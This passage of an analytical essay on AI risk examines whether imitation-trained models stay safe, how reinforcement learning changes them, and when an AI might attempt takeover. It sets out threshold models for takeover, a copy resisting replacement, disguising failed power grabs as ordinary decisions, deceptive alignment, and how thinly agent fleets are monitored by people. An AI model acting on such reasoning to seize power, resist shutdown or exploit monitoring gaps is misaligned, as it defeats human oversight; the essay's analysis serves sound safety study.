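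Every figure here also depends on the engineers knowing how the manager behaves. If her chance of causing a disaster is one in a billion, but they use an imitator whose chance is one in a million, the upper limit on the quantilizer's chance of causing one rises to one in a thousand per choice.

### Does reinforcement teach new reasoning?

Experiments on reasoning give some idea of what reinforcement learning does to an imitator in practice. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied training that rewards a model when a program confirms its answer is correct. They asked whether this teaches the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or makes it more reliable on problems it already could.

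The measure used was pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Invented figures for two problems show why k matters.

| | Base model | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one try | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one try | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better to someone who asks each question once, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

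Yue and colleagues found this pattern with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version. The base models weren't just guessing, since Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems the base model solved in a set of school mathematics questions and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. Distillation, which means training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model, did let the model solve problems that its base model could not.

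If this result holds in general, reinforcement learning acts somewhat like a low temperature does in the chess imitators, making good moves more frequent without adding new ones. One reason is that training can reinforce only behaviour that the model happens to produce. In their training runs, Yue and colleagues used 2,000 problems with eight attempts at each, or 16,000 attempts per pass. A behaviour with probability 2^−20 would appear about once in 65 passes. So the KL penalty may permit a change that training is unlikely to produce, at least at this scale and without intermediate steps toward it.

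Reinforcement learning does not always include a KL penalty to limit the change. Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used one, but Yue and colleagues, following two earlier projects, left it out of their comparison to avoid constraining learning. When they added a small penalty, the model did about as well as before with one try per problem, but much worse with 128.

Later work suggests that their conclusion was a little too strong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some the base model could not solve in 256 tries became solvable, including problems from a separate benchmark. This gain did not show in the overall score because even more problems became unsolvable as training went on. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard method lost 6.3 percent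 of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 percent.

Other results from 2026 conflict on the direction of the overall change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose by 2.1 percentage points with one try but fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent with 64 tries. It concludes that reinforcement does not expand what a model can do. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach a similar conclusion about a one-billion-parameter model. But their model's score with 256 tries rose from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, which counts slightly against that conclusion by Yue and colleagues' measure. Their better evidence is that the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake were no clearer after training than before.

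*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. A single mistake ruins a long chain of reasoning, as it does the manager's 50-step plan, so making each step more reliable can let a model reach solutions that were practically impossible before. Raising a model's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent per step, for example, raises its chance of completing a 200-step chain from about one in 1.4 billion to 13 percent.

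If the 200 steps are emails and purchase orders, greater reliability only helps the model carry out a plan that the manager could have made. But if they are steps in working out what to do, greater reliability lets the model look further ahead. The model could therefore become a better planner than any of its demonstrators without learning any new kinds of steps.

On balance, the evidence suggests that this kind of training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and sometimes adds new ones. That evidence comes from fairly small models and from problems whose answers a program can check. Systems trained with reinforcement learning have found new strategies in games such as Go, so the method itself doesn't rule out new abilities. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would give language models abilities that their base models lack.

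### Training on long tasks

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the idea of deceptive alignment in 2019, thinks reinforcement learning is more dangerous on tasks that affect the world over a long time than on mathematics problems, which end when the model gives its answer. His example in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) is an AI chief executive. Companies have a reason to train such systems because they would be very valuable, but running a business well for years rewards gathering money and influence. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would produce agents that consistently pursue long-term goals. He thinks most such agents would be deceptively aligned, and that rewards for good results would then no longer correct their goals, which could be almost anything.

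The length of the task matters because training reinforces an action only for effects that occur before the model is scored. If the model lends money to a supplier in January to control it by December, it gets credit for that plan if the company scores the whole year, but not if the company scores each email on its own.

In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this route at 20 to 25 percent. He put the chance that text prediction alone would produce a misaligned agent at 5 to 10 percent, and has since lowered that to between 1 and 5 percent because models trained only to predict have kept behaving like predictors. So he largely agrees with Cohen about imitators. In late 2025, he thought the long-task danger had barely arisen, because developers were doing little training on long real-world tasks and modest amounts of reinforcement learning mostly brought out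 characters the base model could already play.

The best reply is that developers start with a model full of human habits, rather than an agent picked at random from all possible ones, and can teach it to accept correction before any long-task training begins. A model that has learned this well may never develop a motive to deceive them. Developers can also check more than results, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning or examining its internal signals, so a deceptive agent would still face pressure to change even if its results were good.

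This reply is convincing for moderate amounts of training. It is less convincing if the task rewards gaining power, because then a model that declines to seek power scores worse, and training discourages the good behaviour it started with. The good behaviour of current models is not much evidence about that case. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike calls work on today's models "easy mode" because they are not yet really superhuman, and Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than people remains untested.

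### Stricter rules for long-term planners

Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat long-term planners more strictly than imitators, and the evidence on reinforcement learning mostly supports this position. An imitator's small errors usually stay small, but training it for reward can reinforce the errors that increase reward until they become routine. The danger grows with the length of the task.

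A language model that began as an imitator and then had some reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A rule that covered every such model would put a system trained on school mathematics in the same class as one trained to run a company for years. It would make more sense to classify these models by how far ahead their training rewards results, how much of that training they had, and how far in total the developer let them depart from the base model.

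Regulators would also need to ask whom an imitator imitates. A company could train a long-term planner and then train a second model to copy it, since distillation can pass on reasoning the second model did not have before. The second model would technically be an imitator, but it would be imitating a machine trained to achieve goals. Cohen and Hutter's observation that no human has ever taken control of humanity would not be reassuring in this case, because the model would not be copying a human.

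A model trained only to imitate people can still become part of a long-term planner, for example when a simple program uses the model's forecasts to choose among 500 leases. So the stricter rules would have to apply to the whole system a company runs, as well as to how it trained the model.

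## How wrong must the goals be before a planner would try to take over?

A planner that looks years ahead still needs a reason to take over. A simple model helps to show what kind of goals would give it one. Suppose an agent puts a value of N on carrying on as it is, F on attempting a takeover and failing, and W on winning. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. That is more than N when

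p > (N − F) / (W − F)

The right-hand side is the agent's threshold. If F is 0 and W is 1, a contented agent that values its present position at 0.9 needs a chance of success above 90 percent, while an ambitious one that values its present position at 0.001 needs a chance above only 0.1 percent. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured such values for an AI system.

An agent's goals determine how likely success must be before it would attempt a takeover, while its planning and resources determine how likely success actually is. The agent decides based on the chance it believes it has, so an AI that had copied human overconfidence might attempt a takeover with far worse odds than it supposed.

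### Which errors lower the threshold

Suppose the imitator that cares only about full calendar slots runs 1,000 calendars now, would run 3 billion if it took over, and would be left with one if it tried and failed. Its threshold for trying depends on how much it values additional calendars.

| How the imitator values calendars | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Every calendar counts equally | about 1 in 3 million |
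| Every tenfold increase counts equally | about 32% |
| Calendars beyond the first 1,000 count for nothing | no chance is high enough |

The goal is equally alien in all three rows, but the threshold ranges from almost nothing to a level the imitator can never reach. So how strange a goal is matters less than whether the agent can get enough of what it wants. Leaving out the ceiling, as in Krueger's example, is therefore a particularly bad error, because it moves an agent from the bottom row to the top one.

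A ceiling gives only partial protection, though. Suppose the imitator in the bottom row wants to be sure it will still have its 1,000 calendars in 50 years, and expects a 1 percent chance each year that somebody will switch it off for good. If it carries on as it is, it has only about a 61 percent chance of still having them. If a successful takeover would guarantee that outcome and a failed one would get it switched off, its threshold for trying falls to about 61 percent.

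Goals also have to extend far enough into the future to make a takeover worthwhile. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the example of someone who mostly wants to win the timed chess game in front of them, and so should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Grace notes that people often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems to care about the very distant future.

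Suppose the imitator's present position is worth 0.5 a year to it. Preparing a takeover lowers this to 0.3 a year for three years, after which it gets 1 a year if it wins and nothing if it fails. An imitator that cares only about the next four years would not attempt a takeover even if success were certain, because carrying on is worth 2.0 and preparing and winning is worth 1.9. One that cares about the next ten years would attempt it if the chance of success were above 59 percent, and one that cares about the next hundred would do so above 51 percent. In this example, a limited horizon gives little protection unless it ends soon after the takeover would.

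### Agents that refuse on principle

Some agents refuse certain actions without weighing the outcomes. An honest office manager, for example, doesn't take money from the petty cash even in weeks when nobody counts it, and she doesn't estimate her chance of being caught before deciding. There is no threshold at which better odds would overcome a refusal like hers.

A strong dislike of taking over is weaker than a refusal. If the dislike lowers the value of an attempt by C, the threshold becomes (N − F + C) / (W − F). With C at 0.5, the ambitious agent's threshold rises from 0.1 percent to 50.1 percent. That would probably stop a planner of human ability, but not a superhuman one with a 90 percent chance of success.

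There are reasons to expect AI systems, especially those that imitate humans, to refuse some actions that would advance their goals. Grace points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so. It might make strategic plans and forecasts for a supermarket chain as a person trying to make the chain profitable would, without ever considering manipulating everybody's brains. Companies may also prefer such systems. As minor, anecdotal evidence, Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This seems fair, although a company that rewards its model only for money saved is not acting on that preference.

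A principle also has to rule out the actions a takeover would use. An imitator could learn from the manager never to steal, lie or threaten, and still take over through a series of contracts, loans and favours, each of which she would have agreed to. She has never needed a rule against the whole plan, so she has none for the imitator to learn.

### Cohen's reasons for tolerating moderate errors

Cohen argued that complete apathy to human life would be a very extreme error. In the 2019 discussion, he also gave three reasons not to fear moderate errors in an imitator's values.

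He doubted that an imitator could know its values were wrong. To know this, it would need both a model of real people and a model of how it differed from them. The model of real people alone would be simpler and would predict them better, so an efficient imitator would use only that. It could not detect any errors that remained.

If this is right, a slightly faulty imitator has no reason to hide its values during training. A person who cares too much about keeping the office running may not realize that everyone else cares less. But the imitator can still act on its values, and it could discover the difference later, when people object to what it does.

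Cohen also expected the operators to keep control of the system. They could offer the imitators incentives to do tasks that people can do, and if everyone was fairly happy, an imitator would have to be "way different from a human" to organise a rebellion that went against everyone's self-interest. In the model's terms, incentives raise the value of carrying on, and the operators' control lowers the chance that a rebellion succeeds.

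The incentives are less clear. Grace thinks AI systems will probably not receive wages, since they won't need them to do the work they were trained for. Cohen thought that any conscious entities inside an accurate imitation would believe they were real humans as long as what they saw resembled the original data. He also thought they would feel well rested at work, but accepted that they would begin to suspect the truth if real people in their position would.

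An accurate copy of a contented manager might work out that it is an AI. It would have her goals but not her salary, her evenings or her house, and the company might be about to replace it with a newer version. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the copy, carrying on is worth 0.02 and a failed attempt is worth 0.01, then it would gain by trying once its chance of success passed about 1 percent. Her threshold might be 90 percent. Nobody knows whether a real imitator would treat its situation this way, but the example suggests that the threshold may be low even when the goals aren't wrong at all, because the copy lacks the circumstances that keep her content.

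Cohen's remaining reason was that humans pursue goals lazily and with common sense, so a faithful imitator would too, even if imitators were in charge. This seems the best of the three reasons because it allows for a faulty goal and relies on the imitator not pushing it very far. But it holds only if the planning stays human-like, and further training can change that.

Cohen suggested judging any scary scenario by asking what the real people would do if the imitator called them in to choose. He assumed they would be well-adjusted. The theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2022 depends on the same question, so it matters a lot what ordinary people would do with a real chance of total power.

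### What human history can tell us

Cohen and Hutter appeal to the historical record. Their critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that nobody has ever been able to control humanity, and the threshold model makes this objection more precise. Everyone who has ever lived has had roughly zero chance of succeeding. If the chance is one in a billion, neither a person with a threshold of 1 percent nor a person with a threshold of 99 percent will try. The absence of a world ruler is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of person is more common.

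Some people in history have gained unchecked power on a smaller scale, and many of them took it by force or refused to give it up. They are poor evidence about office managers, since people who want power are more likely to end up in a position to seize it, but they show that some humans have a low threshold for taking it. Suppose only one demonstrator in a thousand would take total control if offered it. If an imitator copies a random demonstrator on each of a thousand occasions when control is available, the chance that it accepts at least once is 63 percent. Cohen's advice to train on well-adjusted people would help, but it is hard to follow when the training data covers much of the written record.

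A defender of the paper replied on the forum that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid gaining it suddenly. The critic answered that this pace reflects what people can do rather than what they want. That seems right, and gradual growth can also lead to great power. Someone with ten million dollars who doubles it every year has about ten trillion after 20 years.

The critic also gave a reason to worry less about the agents with the lowest thresholds. An agent that values every extra dollar equally will keep staking everything on favourable bets, and will almost certainly go bankrupt. Suppose each bet has a 60 percent chance of doubling its money and otherwise loses it all. After ten bets, its average wealth is about six times what it started with, but the chance that it has anything left is only 0.6 percent. Agents like this would tend to ruin themselves before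 they were powerful enough to take over. A superhuman planner that finds safer bets is much less likely to ruin itself. If each bet succeeds 99 percent of the time, the agent has a 90 percent chance of winning all ten, which would multiply its wealth about a thousandfold.

### Taking control without causing extinction

Cohen and Hutter's other premise is that very few humans would accept human extinction even if they had total control. This is much easier to defend, because anyone who accepted extinction would be accepting the deaths of their own family and friends. The defender on the forum added that people often want power to win praise, and that after extinction nobody would be left to give it.

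But a takeover need not kill anyone. Suppose one person in ten would take total control if they could, and one in 10,000 of those would then let humanity die out. An imitator that copied a random person and was able to take over would have a 10 percent chance of doing so and a 0.001 percent chance of causing extinction. Those shares are guesses, but with almost any plausible pair, takeover would be much more likely than extinction.

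Cohen and Hutter claim only that an imitator would very likely not both gain total control and then cause or allow extinction. Their argument strongly supports that claim, but it gives fairly weak support to the claim that an imitator would not take control at all. Many people who worry about existential catastrophe would count a permanent dictatorship in which everyone survives as one, so the paper's title may lead some readers to expect more than the argument provides.

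### Is value fragile?

The threshold for attempting a takeover is separate from how bad the result would be. The severity depends on how much damage a small error in the agent's goals does once it controls everything. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is "fragile", because leaving a single thing out of an otherwise good description of human values can ruin the resulting future. If the description omits boredom, for example, the future that fits it best might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

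Grace replies that this shows only that values do not survive the complete removal of a component. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose does not look normal. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system trained on a lot of data makes different mistakes. Grace looked at faces generated by a website of imaginary people and found almost none with anything obviously wrong.

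Grace also argues that human values cover a range. People would probably still differ after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Letting an AI system with values in that range decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting other people decide it. Grace admits that human values might not vary in some respects, so that any error there would be catastrophic, but cannot think of a slight difference from human values that would be a disaster.

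The comparison with faces works well for an imitator that acts as its demonstrators typically would, because the website also produces typical faces. A strong planner is more like a search through billions of images for the one that a face-recognition program rates highest. That image may not look like a face at all, because the search favours images that the program overrates.

How much a planner searches matters. Suppose, for example, that the true values of plans follow a bell curve with a typical spread of one point. An imitator has learned to value plans correctly, except that it overrates one in a million by 100 points.

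| Plans considered | Chance of meeting an overrated plan | Best score among ordinary plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1.5 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | about 5 |

A planner that considers ten options, as the office manager might, will almost certainly never come across a plan that its goals overrate. If it considered ten million, it would almost certainly find such a plan and choose it. The same error in its goals is therefore harmless with human-like planning and possibly disastrous with superhuman planning.

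However, this depends on the kind of error. Suppose instead that the imitator misjudges every plan by a random amount of about a tenth of a point. Then about 99 percent of the apparent advantage of the highest-rated of ten million plans is real. Grace is right about errors like these, but Yudkowsky's worry applies to rare, large ones. The face made of green goo suggests that learned models make some large errors too. Nobody knows how common they are in a model of human values, but an imitator has little training in valuing outcomes that no demonstrator faced, and a superhuman planner is most likely to find those outcomes.

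### Human values with too much power

Human values themselves might fail in such situations. Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, observes that machine learning systems often fail in conditions unlike their training, and sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an AI that is trying to help could cause this failure by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up.

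The office manager has fairly reliable views about whether to pay a courier who arrives late, but she has never had to decide how many people should exist in a thousand years, or whether copies of herself should vote. Her answers to those questions might be confident but arbitrary, and a perfect imitator would give the same ones. Dai's argument is an analogy with machines rather than a finding about people, and people do sometimes slow down or ask others when they don't know how to judge a question. An imitator might learn that habit too, but if it ran much faster than a person, it would have less opportunity to wait for others to respond.

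The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a related doubt in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). People's values differ, so if a powerful enough agent pursuing slightly wrong values to the limit would make the future worthless, another human's values might not do any better. Fearing a nearly human AI because value is fragile is therefore also a reason to be wary of giving a human the same power, and someone who would trust most humans with that power has less reason to fear small errors in an AI that imitates them.

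Both conclusions make human-like planning look more important. If a person stops when a plan is good enough and leaves most of the world alone because it isn't her concern, her values may work well enough only because she never pursues them to extremes.

### Would most goals lead to seeking power?

Some researchers have tried to prove that a very wide range of goals normally lead to power-seeking. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe self-preservation and power-seeking as "near-universal consequences of goal-directed optimization". They cite, among other work, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

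Suppose an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If a goal is a ranking of these four outcomes from best to worst, there are 24 possible goals. Shutdown ranks first in six of them, so a perfect planner accepts shutdown for a quarter of the possible goals and stays on for the rest. If staying on gave it 999 outcomes to choose from, it would accept shutdown for only one goal in a thousand.

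That argument assumes perfect planning, but Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that this assumption is not necessary, so the argument may also apply to an imitator that plans like a person. The argument depends on whether changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose a lazier planner treats the top two outcomes as good enough and picks one of them at random. Shutdown is among the top two in half of the rankings, and the planner picks it in half of those cases. On average it accepts shutdown a quarter of the time, the same as the perfect planner.

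This is a problem for anyone who thinks human-like planning removes the incentive to seek power, but it doesn't show that an imitator would seek it, because training does not pick goals at random. The manager goes home at six and lets other people run the office. Suppose that copying her makes each of the six rankings with shutdown at the top 100 times as likely as each of the other 18. Those six then have a combined weight of 600, compared with 18 for the rest, so the imitator accepts shutdown about 97 percent of the time. Calling power-seeking near-universal therefore goes too far if it means that nearly every trained system will seek power.

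Staying on is also a long way from taking over. In 2025, the philosopher Christian Tarsney found some truth in the idea that power is generally useful, but argued that it may often predict little about what an agent will do, because we can't always tell which of the agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For the office imitator, control of the purchasing department might be more useful for some goals and control of the legal department for others. Tarsney thought the idea was more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the office, absolute power would include control of both departments.

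That condition fits a superhuman planner much better than a human-like one. Power is generally useful, so both have some reason to want more of it. But total control is not a realistic option for an AI that imitates an ordinary office worker, and under the threshold model, most goals would then probably be better served by not pursuing it.

### Human drives and superhuman plans

Ordinary human drives may be enough to cause a takeover if the planner is good enough. The contented agent with a threshold of 90 percent doesn't attempt a takeover when its chance of success is one in a million, or even one in two. But if its chance rises to 95 percent, it makes the attempt, even though its goals haven't changed.

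Better planning can also lower the threshold. The examples so far assume that a failed attempt loses the agent nearly everything. A superhuman planner might find a way to attempt a takeover that would look like an ordinary business decision if it failed, so nobody would punish the agent. If failing is worth 0.89 and carrying on is worth 0.9, the contented agent's threshold falls from 90 percent to about 9 percent. How wrong the goals must be therefore depends on how well the agent plans. A weak planner needs very extreme goals to make an attempt worthwhile, but a strong enough one may need little more than a mild preference for being in charge and no principle against taking over.

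Bengio and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the research organisation LawZero, warn that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. They think that training a model to imitate what people write plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, in ways nobody intended. Rewarding the model for its effect on the people who rate it could make the problem worse. Michael Cohen, one of the paper's 16 authors, also thinks that pure imitators are probably safe. The two views are consistent because his argument for safety has always assumed that the imitators' planning stays human-like.

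They propose a system, called Scientist AI, that would learn about human drives without acquiring them. A first stage would convert the manager's email saying that nobody must cut her budget into a record that she wrote those words on a certain date. Rather than learning to continue the email, the model would learn to estimate how likely various statements are to be true, including statements about why she wrote it and whether the cut will happen. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. If the system needed to act, separate software would choose the actions, and the model would check them for harm.

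Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training would push it to do so. This approach is sensible because it aims to remove the drives instead of relying on weak planning to contain them. But the paper gives requirements for the stage that converts the text, not a finished method. The guarantee also doesn't stop people from using the predictor as part of a system that pursues goals.

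If a system with human-like drives did take over, its values would probably not be typical of the people it had copied. Suppose 90 percent of those people would attempt a takeover with probability one in 10,000, and the other 10 percent, who are ruthless, with probability one in 100. About 92 percent of attempts would then come from imitations of the ruthless ones. The same selection applies to human rulers, and is one reason some people think an AI takeover might be better than a human one. Today's AI systems are often kinder and more patient than the average person, while a person willing to seize the world might be vengeful or sadistic.

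However, a future that contained nothing people care about seems more likely if an AI takes over than if a human does, because we know much less about the range of values AI systems could have. If an AI takes over, its training has failed in at least one respect. It might have failed only to learn honesty or respect for human control, and still care about people, but the failure may extend to its values. An AI that imitates people and has kept its demonstrators' values is less risky in this respect. Long training on automated tasks could shrink that advantage, because it rewards drives such as finishing on schedule and avoiding anything the task does not strictly require. Many office managers have both drives, but most of them also care about the people they work with, and an AI trained this way might not.

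## Could planners of human ability take over through number and speed?

One office manager with slightly faulty goals can do only limited damage, but billions of copies of her might do far more. Cohen had said he was pretty sure that seven billion imitators would be enough to take over the world. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter, apparently Wei Dai, asked him why that would not be a potential catastrophe if the imitators had inhuman values.

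Cohen's rough figure of seven billion came from imagining the imitators as a police force, with one watching each person alive. He thought one imitator could realistically watch ten people, and that further discussion might persuade him a thousand imitators were enough. He also thought that perhaps ten could earn the money to run rapidly growing numbers of them. So he had already considered the power of numbers, and was counting on it to protect the world from more dangerous AI.

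He again relied on the operators' control over incentives, which he thought would be enough to restrain agents of merely human intelligence, even in such numbers. Making an imitator happy would take only a little computing time, and the operators would see everything it did and control what it learned. He called this "a dictator's dream". He compared the problem to ruling a vast number of humans, which seemed solvable, judging by history.

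The commenter replied that nobody had yet found a very robust solution, and that holding such power might corrupt the values of the real people in charge. The commenter also doubted that anyone could use imitators to establish a stable world order without triggering a war they might lose.

History gives some support to both. Most slave revolts failed, even where the enslaved greatly outnumbered their owners. But in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where roughly half a million enslaved people lived under about 30,000 white colonists, the revolt of 1791 led to an independent Haiti. A power structure that must last indefinitely needs a very low failure rate, because even a 1 percent chance of collapse each year adds up to a 63 percent chance within a century. Imitators that think ten times as fast as people could do a century's worth of planning for a revolt every ten years.

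Cohen's rewards and punishments also work only while people control the computers. If the company lets its imitators administer the servers they run on, it also gives them the means of punishment.

Cohen and Hutter do not address this problem in their later defence of imitators, and none of the six arguments they rebut concerns large numbers of copies. Their case relies on accurate imitation, but even if each copy imitated the manager perfectly, the group could do something that she, as one person, never could.

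### How many copies could there be?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in detail that AI would not need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity. He set aside why AI systems would want to. He assumed that each could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that they coordinated to overthrow humanity.

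His estimate of their number relies on training a model being much more expensive than running it. In his example, training takes 10^30 calculations and each running copy uses 10^14 a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power that trained the model could run

10^30 / (10^14 × 3.2 × 10^7) ≈ 300 million copies for a year

That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

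Both inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky adapted them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that human-level AI arrives around 2036. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, there would be three million copies, closer to the workforce of a very large company than to that of a country. The estimate could also be too low, because if the developer finished training in three months, the machines used for training could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

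Present numbers are much smaller. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). If they work at human speed around the clock, they match

30,000 × 168 / 40 = 126,000

people working 40 hours a week. This assumes that an agent does as much useful work in an hour as a person does, and that it never waits for anything. The agents are probably much faster than people at some tasks and waste a lot of time on others, so the real figure could be far from 126,000. They are also not pure imitators, since their training included reinforcement learning.

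Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) gives some idea of how a workforce of this size can be monitored. Anthropic's systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If the 30,000 agents made all of them, each made one about every 80 seconds. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The surveillance Cohen wanted is therefore feasible, but people do very little of it. If copies of the office imitator did the watching, a fault in the original could affect them as well as the agents they watch.

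Speed would multiply these numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future model that could run in millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He is describing AI more capable than the best people, but an imitator with the manager's abilities might run just as fast. At ten times human speed, 30,000 imitators would match 1.26 million people. Amodei notes that the physical world, or other software, may respond too slowly for a model to use its full speed. For example, if a landlord answers his email only on Thursdays, an imitator that writes to him on Monday has to wait until then for a reply.

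Growing from 30,000 copies to seven billion would take about 18 doublings, or 18 years if the number doubles annually. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that an economy run by simulated people might double every month or so. At that rate, the growth would take about a year and a half. But other AI systems would be multiplying at the same time. The commenter in 2019 pointed out that less careful developers could build reinforcement learning agents for jobs that need no model of people, using less computation than an imitator would, and start multiplying those. Cohen agreed that this was a good point.

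### Why people do not take over the world

In *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, Alex Altair lists reasons people do not take over the world and asks whether each would also stop an AI of human ability. Altair imagines a single AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The answers change somewhat for many fast imitators with roughly human goals.

| Why people do not take over | Would this still restrain many fast copies of the manager? |
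|---|---|
| They don't want to rule others | Yes, if the imitator learned this well. If it didn't, every copy has the same fault. |
| The effort would be exhausting | Hardly. A fresh copy can replace one that behaves as if it were tired. |
| They could lose their lives, freedom or friends | Less than it restrains her. A copy may risk little if others will carry on, but people might respond by shutting down all of them. |
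| They lack the skill or the resources | Partly. More copies provide more labour, and eventually more money, but no skill that she lacks. |
| They can die in an accident | No, once copies run in several places. |
| They cannot easily improve their own minds | Less. Copies can experiment on one another, though only as well as human engineers could. |
| Others seize the same opportunities | Yes, if rivals have similar AI. |
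| They do better by leaving one another alone | Yes, as long as a fight would be costly and its outcome uncertain. |

Copying and speed remove most of the obstacles that come from having a single human body, but they do not give the manager a new motive. Motive, the top row, therefore matters most for an imitator, whereas Altair could set it aside by assuming an AI that cares only about paperclips.

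A reader of *How dangerous is human-level AI?* added that human power comes almost entirely from other humans, who obey an institution because they expect it to last. A politician can become president because the office already exists, but there is no office of dictator of Earth to fill. The imitators would have to create one or do without human obedience.

Another reader suggested that anyone trying to take power faces roughly a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 percent chance of stopping the attempt, so a single AI would almost certainly fail but one of a thousand might succeed. With those numbers, one AI has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting past every obstacle. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 4 percent for a thousand AIs and 73 percent for 30,000.

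But this treats the attempts as independent, and copies of one imitator would tend to fail at the same obstacle for the same reason. It also assumes that people learn nothing from failed attempts, when somebody would presumably start switching off the other copies after the first few failures.

### Would the copies work together?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a large number of copies may amount to very few minds. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He said that basically ten minds would decide almost everything.

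This is true only if the copies want the same outcome, and copies with identical goals may not. Suppose the manager wants the largest budget for her own office. Each of her ten thousand copies then wants the largest budget for its own office, and they compete as ten thousand different managers would. If she wanted every calendar in the world to be full, the copies would have no reason to compete, and any one of them would give up its own office to help the rest.

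Copies of an AI that accurately imitates ordinary human goals may be less dangerous in large numbers than copies with a stranger, impersonal goal. People care a lot about themselves and their families, and copies that each care about themselves have conflicting interests. However, people also share political and religious aims with millions of others, and have often fought together for them. An error in an aim of that kind could unite the copies.

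The most exact imitation of a human would be a brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to behave as a particular person would. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. For example, a group gains an advantage if its members accept deletion whenever a fresh copy would do the job better. Shulman thought such groups could increase the risk that human values would be overridden, although their ability to cooperate might also help solve global coordination problems.

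This counts against the idea that accurate imitation is enough for safety, since an emulation is about as accurate as imitation can get. The population could become more united than the original person would have been, because the most cooperative copies multiply. But this depends on who does the selecting. A company choosing which versions of its imitator to run would favour those that cooperate with the company and have good reason to remove any that put other copies first.

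Copies do not need superhuman planning to coordinate. Karnofsky notes that they could open email accounts and write to each other, and the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated. It is less clear whether imitators of ordinary people would join a plot against humanity, since some of the people they copy would refuse and others would report it.

### Which tasks can number speed up?

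Thousands of copies can read thousands of contracts in the time one copy takes to read one. They cannot finish a negotiation thousands of times faster, because each offer depends on the answer to the last. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, describes the limit. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among N workers and the rest cannot be divided at all, the work goes faster by a factor of

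1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

| Share of the work that divides | Speed-up with 10 copies | Speed-up with 30,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | about 100 |

If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, 30,000 copies finish only about twice as fast as ten. AI companies already run into this limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks in its research, and notes that a failure at any one stage can hold up the whole process.

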